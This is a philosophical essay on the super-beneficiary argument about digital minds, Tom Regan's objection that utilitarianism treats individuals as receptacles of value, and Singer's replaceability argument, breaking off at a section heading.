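# Persons as Ends or Receptacles of Value: Regan's Objection and the Super-Beneficiary Argument

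## What is the super-beneficiary argument?

The super-beneficiary argument in moral philosophy concerns humans and digital minds, which are computer-based minds that could matter morally for their own sake. A super-beneficiary is a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own welfare. If digital minds of this kind are possible, and if resources ought to go wherever they produce the most welfare, then it seems that nearly everything, perhaps the future itself, ought to go to them and not to humans. The philosopher Tom Regan objected that utilitarians treat individuals as receptacles, mere places where something valuable such as pleasure occurs. His objection seems to apply here, but it is less obvious whom the argument treats as receptacles, the humans who lose out or the digital minds that gain. It is also unclear whether a view can protect the humans without making digital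 welfare count for less.

### Welfare, moral status and persons

Welfare is how well a life goes for the being that lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the usual division into hedonist theories (pleasure and the absence of pain), desire theories (getting what one wants) and objective list theories (goods such as knowledge or friendship, which make a life better by some standard beyond the person's own attitudes).

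A being has moral status when its interests count for its own sake. A cow has moral status, for example, if its own interests give us a reason not to hurt it, apart from the money we would lose on a damaged hide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes two main ways to understand this. For utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that yields the most welfare overall, a being has moral status if its welfare counts toward the total. For others, moral status gives people reasons to act for the being's sake, and these reasons come before any calculation of total welfare and may conflict with it.

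When an act changes how many beings exist, a utilitarian has to decide whether the welfare of new beings counts toward the total. On the total view it does, and the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. The guide *Population Ethics* writes this sum as N × Q, the number of individuals times their average welfare. A world of 100 people at welfare level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both total 1,000, so they are equally good on the total view.

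The rival vocabulary is that of persons and ends. A person is a self-conscious being that is to some degree rational and autonomous. This definition doesn't require a biological body, so a digital mind could be a person. An end in itself is a being that places limits on how others may treat it and matters for more than what it yields. Dignity is the status of such a being, and welfare gains to others do not cancel it. Contemporary writers on moral status mean something close to this by "full moral status". They think it is ordinarily wrong to kill a being with that status, even to save several others like it, and that the pleasure someone might take in the killing is not even a weak reason for it.

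### The utility monster

The super-beneficiary argument descends from Robert Nozick's thought experiment about "utility monsters" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). These imagined creatures gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than the others lose. Each sacrifice raises total utility, so a utilitarian seems bound to approve the next one too, until everyone has been sacrificed in "the monster's maw". Nozick considered this an embarrassment for utilitarianism.

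Maximizing total welfare would give the monster all the bread because it gains more from each additional loaf than anyone else would. Suppose a loaf adds 1 unit to an ordinary person's welfare and 100 to the monster's, however much the monster has already eaten. Each loaf moved from an ordinary person to the monster then raises the total by 99. This would be true even if the monster were the most miserable creature in the world, provided each loaf still did it that much good.

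In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit doubted that anyone could imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives. But he also pointed out that a large enough population can play the same role as the utility monster, because the number of possible lives has no conceptual limit. On the total view, enough modest lives outweigh any fixed number of excellent ones.

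### Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argued that computer technology could make the monster in Nozick's thought experiment real. The paper circulated as a draft before it became a chapter of the Oxford volume *Rethinking Moral Status* (Shulman and Bostrom 2021). Shulman and Bostrom thought "monster" a potentially offensive word for beings with unusually great needs or unusually good lives, so they replaced it with two terms. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources, and a super-patient has a higher moral status than a human.

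The two terms mark different reasons for favouring a being. If a painkiller would relieve a digital mind of an agony worse than any a human can feel, the mind has the stronger interest, and one can favour it while holding that its moral status is the same as everyone else's. A super-patient would come first even if its pain were no worse than the human's, because its higher status would make its pain count for more. Shelly Kagan has defended the view that how much a being's interests count should depend on its status, but many philosophers think that humans already have full moral status and that nothing could have more. Shulman and Bostrom mostly set super-patients aside and need only the weaker assumption that a digital mind could have a moral status at least equal to a human's.

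They list nine paths by which digital minds could get superhuman amounts of welfare out of resources. Three concern how much life a given amount of resources can support: reproductive capacity, cost of living and subjective speed. Others concern how much welfare a given stretch of life contains, which depends on one's theory of welfare. Hedonists can point to hedonic skew (spending more time on the pleasant part of the scale) and hedonic range (pleasures beyond the human scale). Desire theorists can point to inexpensive preferences, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, and to superhumanly strong preferences. Objective list theorists can point to superhuman knowledge, friendship, virtue and achievement. The last path is mind scale. Minds of exactly human size would be the most efficient only by coincidence, so very small or very large minds may do better.

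Cost of living is the simplest of the nine. A digital mind needs hardware and electricity but no housing, food or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much time lived, without assuming that digital lives are happier than human ones.

A digital mind with humanlike abilities might think thousands of times faster than a human, perhaps millions, since computer clocks already tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. If subjective time is what matters, such a mind could get thousands of years of life from one calendar year. Unlike a human, it could also keep benefiting from extra money at a nearly constant rate by buying more hardware to run faster, until it approached the limits of the technology.

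The case for hedonic range starts from evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, whereas no single meal or mating matters nearly as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have made human pains far more intense than human pleasures. An engineer not constrained by that history could build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human pain.

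Shulman and Bostrom think their conclusion is robust because the list is long and only one path has to work, but some paths are more solid than others. David Mathers questioned several in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a companion post to the *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* (2022) that Mathers wrote for the research group Arb. Mathers found little argument in the paper for preferences of superhuman strength, and doubted that the greatest possible pleasure can be more intense in one conscious mind than in another. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might also get stuck repeating it, which a hedonist could accept but which would be bad on any view on which a balance of different goods matters. Mathers also noted that the paper gives hardly any evidence for its claim about cost of living, which is a fair complaint but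 no reason to think the claim false. None of these doubts applies to subjective speed, since a faster mind could have more pleasures of ordinary strength.

### One mind or many

Mathers's main objection is to the first path Shulman and Bostrom list, reproductive capacity, which is the ability to make copies quickly. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that is very good at turning resources into its own welfare. A million digital minds that each use as many resources as a human, and get as much welfare from them, would together have a great deal of welfare, but none of them would be a super-beneficiary. As a group, they would also be no more efficient than a million humans. If such minds came to outnumber humans many times over, they would have most of the world's welfare, but only because there were so many of them. Mathers thought the paper confuses having a large population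 with having super-beneficiaries, but allowed that the mistake might only be a misplaced subsection.

That charitable reading is probably what Shulman and Bostrom intended. In the abstract of an early draft, they had already separated mass-produced minds with interests much like those of humans, whose claims win by adding up, from single minds whose own interests are much stronger. But the difference matters more than a misplaced subsection suggests. A digital mind that lives as well as a human on a hundredth of the resources counts as a super-beneficiary by the definition. Once it has what it needs, however, it may have little use for more, and then it is no utility monster, because it leaves the rest for others. To absorb the rest, one has to create more such minds and add up their gains. A mind that can use more resources to run faster without limit, or to scale up its pleasures, can absorb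 them all by itself. Nozick's monster is a single mind of this kind, whereas Parfit's example relies on adding up the gains of a large population.

### The argument in two versions

Shulman and Bostrom ask how to view the prospect of creating super-beneficiaries and how to respond if they already exist. Each question has its own version of the argument. The version about creation can go as follows.

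1. Digital minds can have welfare, and a moral status at least equal to that of humans.
2. With mature technology, resources spent on creating and running digital minds would yield far more welfare than the same resources spent on humans.
3. The best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, including that of beings newly created (the total view).
4. People ought to bring about the best outcome they can.
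5. So people ought to put their resources into creating digital super-beneficiaries, and to keep humans going only so far as this adds more to the sum than another use of the same resources.

The version about sharing starts later, when the new minds are already there.

1. Super-beneficiaries exist, with a moral status at least equal to that of humans.
2. However resources are divided, the next unit would do a super-beneficiary more good than it would do a human.
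3. Equal gains in welfare count equally, whoever gets them.
4. Resources ought to go where they add most to the sum of welfare.
5. So all resources ought to go to the super-beneficiaries, even if humanity dies out as a result, once humans are no longer useful to them.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that this last conclusion is what simple utilitarianism comes to, assuming everybody complies.

Much of the resistance to the creation version is to its third premise. Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. One theory that captures this is an individual-affecting view (usually called "person-affecting" in the literature), on which an act is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist whatever is chosen. On such a view, nobody has a reason to create super-beneficiaries for the sake of their happy lives, and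 there is a reason not to if their arrival would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version has consequences few would accept. Climate policies alter who gets born, so on the strict view there would be no moral reason to spare future generations the effects of a warmer planet. Mathers rightly found this reply too quick. Someone can think it neutral to add happy people without thinking that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. There are also intermediate positions, which give existing people extra weight but still give some to others.

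None of this answers the sharing version, in which the minds already exist and have welfare to gain, so a view that restricts concern to existing individuals includes them. Accepting the sharing argument can therefore be a reason to reject the argument for creating such minds. Nicholas Agar, for example, has argued that humans have moral reason to oppose the creation of "posthumans" whose claims would override their own.

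The fourth premise of the sharing version is the one to deny, and many non-utilitarians do. They think that duty does not require people to give away all their own property, and that it is wrong to take other people's property and give it to whoever would gain most. Shulman and Bostrom grant this, but they argue that even if nobody violates anyone's rights, super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to public aid and scarce natural resources. They add that a principle as ordinary as equal stipends for all could drain a treasury if digital minds multiplied fast enough.

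### The compromise

Having built the argument, Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend acting on its conclusion. They compare three policies:

- **A:** Humans get everything (100%).
- **B:** Super-beneficiaries get everything (100%).
- **C:** Humans get 0.01% and super-beneficiaries get the other 99.99%.

On the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B, since it gives up only one part in ten thousand of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, C may also be more than 90% as desirable as A, because an economy run with digital minds could be so rich. If it grew to a million times the size of today's, 0.01% of it would still be a hundred times everything humanity now has. They therefore favour making C more likely, even if that makes both A and B less likely. Their reasons include that either side might be wrong about morality and that a compromise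 both sides can accept is safer than a contest. They add that the compromise should include measures against creating minds with superhumanly bad lives, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off.

The figure of 90% is the argument's weak point. Mathers pointed out that it does not follow from the size of the economy alone. It also depends on the assumption that humans get very little from resources beyond some high standard of living, which the paper does not spell out. Bostrom himself had allowed in an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), that a technologically mature world might contain new, resource-intensive ways for humans to reach very high welfare. If so, the missing 99.99% could matter a good deal to humans.

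Shulman and Bostrom defend C as a sensible way to allow for uncertainty and avoid conflict, and they leave open whether the correct moral theory would rank it best. A utilitarian who was sure of the premises and strong enough not to need a bargain would still slightly prefer B. So humans keep their small share because letting them have it sacrifices little value and because people are unsure, not because taking it away would wrong them.

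### How likely such minds are

Forecasts about super-beneficiaries are few and speculative. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's. For one question, respondents assumed that the first digital mind would be created by 2040 through machine learning. They then estimated what share of all digital welfare, ten years after that, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was zero.

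Respondents who expected little from such minds thought ten years was too short for the technical breakthroughs, and saw no commercial reason to build one enormous mind when many small ones would be cheaper and easier to manage. Some doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, or that "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything. Respondents who expected more saw no clear upper limit on digital welfare, and mentioned fast hardware and the possibility that utilitarians would build such minds on purpose. Some also thought such minds would account for either most of the total welfare or none of it, because even a few of them would be enough to make up most of the total.

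These answers are weaker evidence against the super-beneficiary argument than they may seem. Caviola and Saad asked about the welfare capacity of a single mind, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary by how efficiently it turns resources into well-being. A mind that lived exactly as well as a human on a thousandth of the resources would therefore be a super-beneficiary, but the survey question didn't cover such minds. Ten years is also a short horizon for an argument about mature technology. And the same respondents expected total digital welfare to grow very fast, with median estimates that the collective welfare capacity of digital minds would match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, which is a reason to discount the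 billion-human estimate more than the 7.5% figure.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) separately estimated the number of AI systems with observable traits such as steady goals, a stable personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence. One method added up the likely demand for virtual friends, assistants, robots and similar systems. Its median estimates were about 5 million in 2030 and 253 million in 2035, with the upper end of the range at 2.3 billion and 20 billion respectively. The other method started from the supply of AI chips. If 0.01% of computing capacity went to digital minds, it could support about 44 million in 2030 and 532 million in 2035. Shiller thinks there could be billions by 2050.

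These are counts of systems that look like candidates for moral concern, and Shiller deliberately leaves open whether any of them is conscious or has welfare. Many would also run only part of the time, with a virtual friend estimated to run six hours a week. Still, on both sets of forecasts, a vast population of digital minds, each with a roughly human capacity for welfare, looks likelier over the next few decades than a single mind with an enormous capacity. In that case, no one digital mind would need to have more at stake than a human does. The case for giving them nearly everything would then depend on adding up the welfare of separate individuals, which Regan objects to as treating them like receptacles of value.

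## What does it mean to treat someone as a receptacle?

The philosopher Tom Regan, who spent much of his career arguing that animals have rights, made the receptacle objection in his book *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) and in a 1985 essay with the same title. He aimed it at Peter Singer, a utilitarian who had already argued that an animal's interests count as much as the similar interests of a human. Regan wanted many of the same reforms as Singer, but he thought utilitarianism was the wrong basis for them because it had no place for the value of individual animals or humans.

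### The cup and the liquid

Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, grants that utilitarians believe in a kind of equality, since they give a pain the same weight whether a human or a dog feels it. But this equality applies to satisfactions and frustrations, and Regan thinks it leaves out the individuals who have them. He compares the individual to a cup that may hold a sweet liquid, a bitter one or a mixture. Only the liquid has value, and the sweeter it is, the better. For a utilitarian, he says, our satisfactions are the sweet liquid and our frustrations the bitter, and we ourselves, like the cup, have no value and therefore no equal value.

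A cup is still useful because it holds the liquid. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, explains the charge as being that the individual has the instrumental worth of an empty bucket. A utilitarian can therefore take very good care of people and still be open to Regan's objection, if the care is only for the sake of the value they contain.

Replacing pleasure with another good does not answer Regan's objection. Singer held that self-aware beings are not mere receptacles because what matters about them is their preferences, including the preference to go on living. According to Allegri (2019), in *Respect, Inherent Value, Subjects-of-a-Life*, Regan sided with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had complained that Singer only exchanged receptacles of pleasure for receptacles of preferences. The same could be said of an objective list theory that counts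 only the total amount of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Even if these things are good for people, the theory still treats people as receptacles for them.

### Aunt Bea

Regan's "key objection" to utilitarianism is that it adds up the satisfactions and frustrations of different individuals, and he illustrates the objection with an imaginary murder. Aunt Bea is old, inactive and sour, but not physically ill, and she wants to go on living. She is rich, and her nephew will inherit her money, but she refuses to give him any now. If he got it soon, he could make a fortune, and he would give a large sum to a children's hospital to reduce his taxes. Her doctor is willing to help kill her, there is very little chance of getting caught, and the nephew expects to get over any guilt.

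Suppose that Bea's remaining years would contain 20 units of welfare, and that killing her brings 500 units to the children, their families and the nephew. The total goes up by 480. Regan concludes that if no other option does better, a utilitarian has to say that killing her was right, and even a duty.

The details make the story more repellent than it needs to be and weaken it slightly. A strict utilitarian would tell the nephew to skip the beach and give the hospital everything, because that would do more good. But the objection is just as strong if he does, because it would still be wrong to kill Bea for her money, however well he spent it.

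Utilitarians usually answer such cases by pointing to side effects. Murders come to light, and patients stop trusting their doctors. Regan's story leaves little room for this answer because the killing stays secret. Utilitarians can add that people who think they have found a beneficial murder are nearly always mistaken, so everyone does better with a firm rule against it. That is a good reason not to attempt one, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the killing in the story, where the nephew is not mistaken. Utilitarians could say that he gambled recklessly with total welfare, but that explanation has little to do with Bea herself.

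### Three complaints in one metaphor

The cup analogy and the murder example illustrate slightly different points. "Receptacle" covers at least three complaints, and one can be true of a theory even if the others are not.

1. The value complaint: experiences are valued and individuals are not. Bea's pleasures and pains count, but Bea doesn't.
2. The replacement complaint: individuals are interchangeable. If one cup breaks, another that holds as much will do just as well.
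3. The sacrifice complaint: one individual may be sacrificed for others. Bea may be killed because the children gain more than she loses.

Aunt Bea is sacrificed but not replaced, since the children who benefit already exist. For a case of replacement, suppose someone painlessly kills a woman with 20 units of welfare ahead of her and creates another woman who will have 20 units. Nobody else gains anything, so if this seems wrong, it can't be because the first woman was sacrificed for a larger benefit. Regan had this complaint about replacement in mind too. Lengauer (2020), in *Tom Regan's Philosophy of Animal Rights*, quotes the phrase "replaceable receptacles" from Regan's 1983 book.

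The value complaint can also apply to a theory when the sacrifice complaint doesn't, and vice versa. A theory could hold that only experiences have value, but forbid making one individual's experiences worse in order to improve another's. This theory would protect Bea, but it would still imply that nothing about her has value except her experiences. Another theory could hold that every individual is precious, and therefore require people to keep as many individuals alive as possible. It would permit killing one person to save five. This theory doesn't value only experiences, but the person killed would still have been sacrificed.

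This second theory shows the limits of claiming that individuals have value. If the aim is still to have as much value as possible, that claim resolves the value complaint but not the other two. A woman of equal value could still replace the first woman without any loss to the total. Regan's own alternative therefore needs both an account of what individuals are worth and a principle about how to treat beings with that worth.

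### Inherent value

Regan starts from a principle of justice that almost nobody disputes, which is to treat individuals alike unless they differ in a relevant way. The principle doesn't specify which differences are relevant. Perfectionists (Regan's examples are Aristotle and Nietzsche) think that individuals with greater intellectual or artistic gifts deserve better treatment. As Allegri recounts, Regan rejected this view because nobody earns the gifts they are born with. He had already rejected the utilitarian account, which weighs everyone's interests equally, because of cases like Aunt Bea's. So he supposed that individuals have a value of their own, which he called inherent value. It differs from intrinsic value, his term for the value of experiences such as pleasure.

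Regan postulated inherent value because he thought a moral theory works better with it. He did not claim to have observed it or deduced it from facts about the brain. In *The Day May Come*, an article on legal rights for animals, Regan (2004) credits this method to Immanuel Kant. On Regan's reading, Kant knew that values do not follow from facts, and postulated that human persons are ends in themselves because he saw no other way to make sense of the duties people have to one another. Regan then applied the method to children under two, whom Kant's theory leaves out because they can't reflect on right and wrong. Yet if researchers cut up neglected toddlers to find cures for other people, they would wrong the toddlers. Regan argued that if the duty is the same, one should postulate the same value.

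In the preface to the 2004 edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan explained that inherent value doesn't depend on how happy, talented, deserving or useful someone is. It is also categorical, meaning that an individual either has it or lacks it, and all who have it have it equally. In the original book, he wrote that a criminal has as much of it as a saint, and an unloved person as much as a popular one.

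The claim that inherent value does not depend on happiness matters most for super-beneficiaries. In a sentence that both Allegri and Edwards quote, Regan wrote that people with more pleasant or happier lives do not "therefore have greater inherent value". On his view, a digital mind with a thousand times a human's welfare would have the same inherent value as the human.

Regan held that the inherent value of individuals and the intrinsic value of pleasures have no common scale, so no amount of pleasure can outweigh an individual. If they shared a scale, inherent value would just be another quantity to add to the total. Even if Bea's inherent value came to 10,000 units, killing her for the sake of a large enough hospital would still be justified.

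Regan argued on moral grounds that everyone who has inherent value has it equally, because otherwise the theory could be used to defend slavery or sexual discrimination. This is a strong reason not to rank human beings by their intelligence, but a weaker reason to think that every kind of being with inherent value must have the same amount.

### Subjects-of-a-life and the respect principle

Regan's next step was to say who has inherent value. His answer was anyone who is a subject-of-a-life, his term for a being with a mental life of some complexity that can go well or badly for that being. In the 1983 book he listed what this involves:

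- beliefs and desires;
- perception, memory and a sense of the future, including one's own future;
- an emotional life, with feelings of pleasure and pain;
- interests, both in the sense of caring about things and in the sense that things can be good or bad for one;
- the ability to act in pursuit of one's desires and goals;
- a psychophysical identity over time, so that it is the same individual from one day to the next;
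- a welfare of one's own, which doesn't depend on being useful or interesting to anybody else.

A being can meet all of these conditions without being rational or autonomous enough to count as a person. Toddlers meet them, and Regan argued that dogs and cows do too. A being that can feel pain but has no memory or expectations does not meet them. Regan treated meeting the conditions as sufficient for inherent value, and left open whether things that don't meet them, such as trees and rivers, might also have it.

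The final step is the respect principle, which requires treating those who have inherent value in ways that respect it. This means never treating them merely as means to the best total result. Lengauer quotes Regan's later statement that if the book has a central thesis, it is this principle. Regan derived from it a right not to be harmed just because others will benefit, and special rules for emergencies in which some innocent individual will be harmed whatever one does.

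This principle protects Aunt Bea. Her nephew must respect her inherent value, and under the principle, that rules out killing her for the hospital's sake. The principle also forbids killing someone to make room for an equally happy successor. So although "receptacle" is a complaint about value, Regan's theory relies mostly on a rule about treatment to determine what people may do. Someone could accept the rule and doubt the value behind it, as several of Regan's critics did.

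### Is inherent value a mystery?

Mary Anne Warren believed that animals have rights, though weaker ones than people have. In *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position*, she objected that Regan mostly explains what inherent value is not. He says that it isn't happiness or usefulness, and that it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the individual. Warren thought this left a mysterious property that readers have to take on faith. She argued that if inherent value rests on some natural property, Regan could name that property, explain why it matters and drop the talk of inherent value, and that if it rests on none, there is no clear reason to believe in it.

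She also found the link between inherent value and the subject-of-a-life criterion puzzling. Inherent value is supposed to be independent of the value of a being's experiences, so it is unclear why having certain kinds of experience is evidence of it. If the answer is that a subject's life can go better or worse for it, that is also true of any being that can suffer, including those too simple to have the capacities Regan lists. Rights also do not obviously follow from inherent value, since one can think that a mountain is valuable in itself without thinking that it has rights.

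Regan can answer part of this. He said openly that inherent value is a postulate, and a postulate is justified by what it explains, much as physicists first accept an unseen particle because of its effects. His general defence was that a theory without inherent value would be simpler but would give worse answers. Warren's point about mountains is harder to rebut, because it shows that the respect principle is a further assumption that doesn't follow from inherent value alone. Her question about simple sentient beings is harder still, and Regan gives no very satisfying reason for requiring memory and a sense of the future.

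R. G. Frey, a utilitarian who denied that animals or humans have rights, thought nothing supported the claim of equal value. Regan quotes him as seeing "no reason to pretend" that a life he would not wish on his worst enemy is as valuable as a normal adult's. For Frey, the value of a life depends on its quality, and its quality on how rich it is or could become. Regan replied that Frey had confused the value of a life with the value of the individual living it. A man with severe dementia may have a much worse life than he had before, but he has not become a lesser individual whom others may use.

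The distinction between the value of a life and the value of the individual living it is a good one, and it applies directly to digital minds. Frey's view implies that a digital mind with a far richer life than any human's has a more valuable life. Regan could agree and still deny that the mind is a more valuable individual. This reply clarifies Regan's view but gives Frey no reason to accept it. To give him one, Regan has to return to the verdicts that utilitarians get wrong. But by Regan's own account, Frey was willing to accept even the judicial execution of the innocent if his theory required it, so cases like Aunt Bea's would not persuade him.

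Jan Narveson's broader worry about this method was that two contradictory principles might both fit people's moral intuitions. Regan answered that fitting intuitions was only one of his five tests for a theory, along with consistency, precision, scope and simplicity. He used "intuitions" to mean the beliefs people keep after thinking coolly and impartially, and he admitted that a theory could pass all five tests without anyone knowing it to be true. His answer seems reasonable, but it leaves inherent value as only one of several possible explanations of why killing Bea would be wrong. Allegri mentions the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, who bases animals' rights on their interests alone and thinks that inherent value adds nothing.

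### The sharp line

If inherent value has no degrees, there must be a point at which it begins. Warren thought this implausible, since the capacities on Regan's list seem to come in degrees. Fish, for example, have some memory and perhaps a little foresight, and it is unclear how much would be enough. On Regan's theory, she wrote, a spider has either the same right to life as a human or no right to life at all, and only the gods know which. Regan's advice was to give doubtful animals the benefit of the doubt, but someone who did this for every insect could hardly walk down a path without worrying about stepping on ants.

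Regan did not claim to know where the line falls. He adopted what he called a conservative policy and argued only about mentally normal mammals at least a year old, which are above the line wherever it is. He later added birds, and thought that fish might qualify. This is a sensible way to argue against factory farming without first deciding whether spiders are above the line. But it doesn't answer Warren's deeper question of why there should be a line at all when the underlying capacities vary by degrees.

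Edwards turned the point into an argument against equality. Every item on the list is an ability that mammals have to very different degrees, so some mammals are subjects-of-a-life to a greater degree than others and should have correspondingly more inherent value. Edwards had humans and dogs in mind and did not discuss what his argument implies for digital minds. A digital mind with vastly better memory, foresight and emotional range than any human would be more of a subject-of-a-life, and its higher status would make it a super-patient as well as a super-beneficiary.

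The philosopher Lilly-Marlene Russow noticed a related danger in a passage that Lengauer quotes. Explaining an individual's inherent value by the intrinsic value of its experiences would make inherent value less mysterious, but a being capable of more valuable experiences could then have more of it, which Regan wanted to avoid. His refusal to explain inherent value in terms of welfare makes the idea obscure, but it also prevents a super-beneficiary from outranking everyone else.

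Allegri proposes a middle position, in which inherent value rises with mental complexity up to a threshold and is equal for every being above it. He borrows a comparison from John Rawls: all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, though some are nearer the centre. If ordinary humans are above the threshold, no digital mind can have more inherent value than they do, however intelligent it is. The proposal would lower the status of many animals, which Regan would have strongly opposed, and one can still ask why value should stop rising at that threshold. But someone who accepts it can concede a good deal to Warren and Edwards without ranking digital minds above humans.

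### Does the metaphor mislead?

Singer himself used the image of a receptacle to explain the argument that a new animal can make up for the killing of another. But in *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) warned readers not to take the image too seriously, because a precious liquid can exist outside its container, whereas pleasure can't exist apart from a conscious being. He concluded that even on the total view, it is a mistake to think of sentient beings merely as receptacles.

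Singer is right about the difference. No one can pour Bea's enjoyment into somebody else, and anyone who wants more pleasure in the world has to make some particular being feel it. But someone can value a thing without valuing what it depends on. A flame needs something to burn, yet a person who wants only light will use up one candle after another without regret. Singer's remark therefore corrects the image but doesn't answer the complaints about replacement and sacrifice. To answer the value complaint, a utilitarian needs the stronger claim that Wilson (2006) makes in *Respect of Utilitarianism*, that valuing a pleasure is already a way of valuing the individual who feels it, or an argument like that of Chappell (2015), who separates several versions of the objection in *Value Receptacles* and rejects each of them.

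### Could a digital mind be a subject-of-a-life?

Nothing on Regan's list requires a being to have a biological body, belong to a particular species or have been born. He also thought it a mistake to define persons as human beings, since the idea of nonhuman persons, such as angels or intelligent aliens, makes sense. A digital mind that remembered its past, had hopes for its future, felt pleasure and pain, and acted on its own desires would seem to qualify, and it would then have the same inherent value as a human or a dog. A system that behaved as if it had emotions without feeling anything, however convincingly, would not meet the condition about pleasure and pain.

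The hardest item is psychophysical identity over time. An animal has one body, which normally makes it easy to say which animal it is. But someone might pause a digital mind for a year, move it to another machine or run two copies of it at once. In 2004, Regan limited his discussion of persons to flesh-and-blood ones and set aside the problem of what keeps a person the same over time. The word "psychophysical" need not exclude computers, which are physical too. But a mind started for a single task and then deleted may not last long enough to have a future to look forward to.

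It would also be hard to tell whether a digital mind met the conditions. According to Allegri, Regan's evidence that other mammals are conscious is that their nervous systems resemble those of humans and that they share an evolutionary history in which consciousness probably helped animals survive. A digital mind has neither, except perhaps one that closely copied a human brain. If Shiller's forecasts are even roughly right, Regan's principle of giving the benefit of the doubt would then cover an enormous number of cases. Warren's problem with the ants arises here too, except that people can decide how many doubtful digital minds to build.

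Warren's own view would be easier to apply to some digital minds. She thought people have stronger rights than most animals because people can settle conflicts by reasoning with each other, and that humans should regard any animals they can learn to reason with as moral equals. She also thought that only sentient beings have rights. By the same reasoning, a digital mind that is sentient and can be persuaded by a good argument would be a moral equal, and we would not need to check what it remembers or expects.

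Other digital minds might be sentient and still fail Regan's test. Suppose an engineer wants as much pleasure as possible from each unit of electricity and leaves out everything that doesn't contribute to pleasure. The result might be a mind that feels intense bliss but has no memory, desires or sense of the future. On a hedonist view, it could be one of the most efficient super-beneficiaries. It would not be a subject-of-a-life, and Allegri notes that Regan sometimes seemed willing to let utilitarian calculations decide how we treat merely sentient beings. In those passages, at least, Regan seems to allow that some beings are much like receptacles.

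## When can one being be replaced by another without moral loss?

A being is replaceable if we can kill it painlessly and make up for the loss by creating another being with as good a life. Regan objected that utilitarians have to consider everyone replaceable. Peter Singer, his main target, thought that some animals are replaceable and people are not, and he tried for more than thirty years to explain the difference. He started from an argument about pigs that is older than either of them.

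### Stephen's pig

The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that kindness to animals was the weakest argument for vegetarianism, because there would be no pigs if nobody ate them: "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, by Delon, recounts the reply of the animal rights campaigner Henry Salt, who called this "the logic of the larder" and thought it rested on a confusion. People who are already alive can be glad of it, he argued, but there is nobody in "the abyss of the non-existent" for whom never living would be worse. Salt added that the same reasoning would excuse almost any treatment of a creature, including a human, that owed its life to its owner's plans for it.

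Singer sided with Salt in the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975), but changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics* (1979), where he developed Stephen's quip into an argument. A farmer who kills a pig deprives it of future pleasures, but the money from the pork pays for another pig that would not otherwise have lived. If the new pig's life is at least as pleasant as the rest of the old pig's life would have been, replacing the old pig does not reduce the total pleasure in the world. Allegri (2025), in *Peter Singer's Animal Ethics*, gives the example of a farmer with ten contented hens, each at a welfare level of 10. Eating three hens lowers the total from 100 to 70, and raising three equally contented hens brings it back to 100.

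The argument assumes pleasant lives, painless deaths and no distress to the other animals, so it can't justify factory farming. Singer points out that the argument's best-known recent defenders, such as the food writer Michael Pollan, also condemn factory farms.

### Whose welfare counts

A utilitarian who holds the total view has to accept the replaceability argument, at least in principle. If ten people each have a welfare of 10, one can add 50 to the total by making each of them 5 better off or by creating five more people at level 10. The total view counts these two changes as equally good, so creating a new life can make up for the loss of another.

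Singer contrasted this with what he called the prior existence view, a utilitarian form of the individual-affecting view that counts only those who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, nobody is replaceable. The farmer who eats three hens causes a loss of 30, and the pleasures of hens that don't yet exist give him no reason to create them.

The prior existence view has trouble with bad lives. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will suffer constantly and die within a year or two. Almost everyone thinks they should not conceive one. But the child will exist only if they conceive it, so on the prior existence view its suffering is no reason against doing so. If the suffering does count, it is hard to explain why a happy child's happiness would not be a reason to conceive that child. Singer found no good explanation, and this pushed him towards the total view.

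He also thought that defenders of meat would regret relying on that view. If it is good to create happy beings, it is presumably good to create as many as the planet can hold. That would mean replacing nearly all humans with a much larger number of small happy animals, such as mice. This is the super-beneficiary argument with mice in place of computers. A meat eater could reply that it is better to create happy people than happy mice. But most farmland can feed more people with crops than with meat, so this reply supports vegetarianism.

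The argument cannot be limited to animals either. Singer imagines a society in which every newborn child has a clone, genetically modified so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily in nurseries until the original children, by then adults, need organs. Doctors then kill the clones painlessly, and the fees pay for the next generation of clones. If Buddhists objected, a modern Stephen could tell them that the clone has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for organs. Singer doubts that anyone can use the argument to defend eating bacon and still condemn the organ bank, unless they think that belonging to the human species matters in itself.

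### Two mothers

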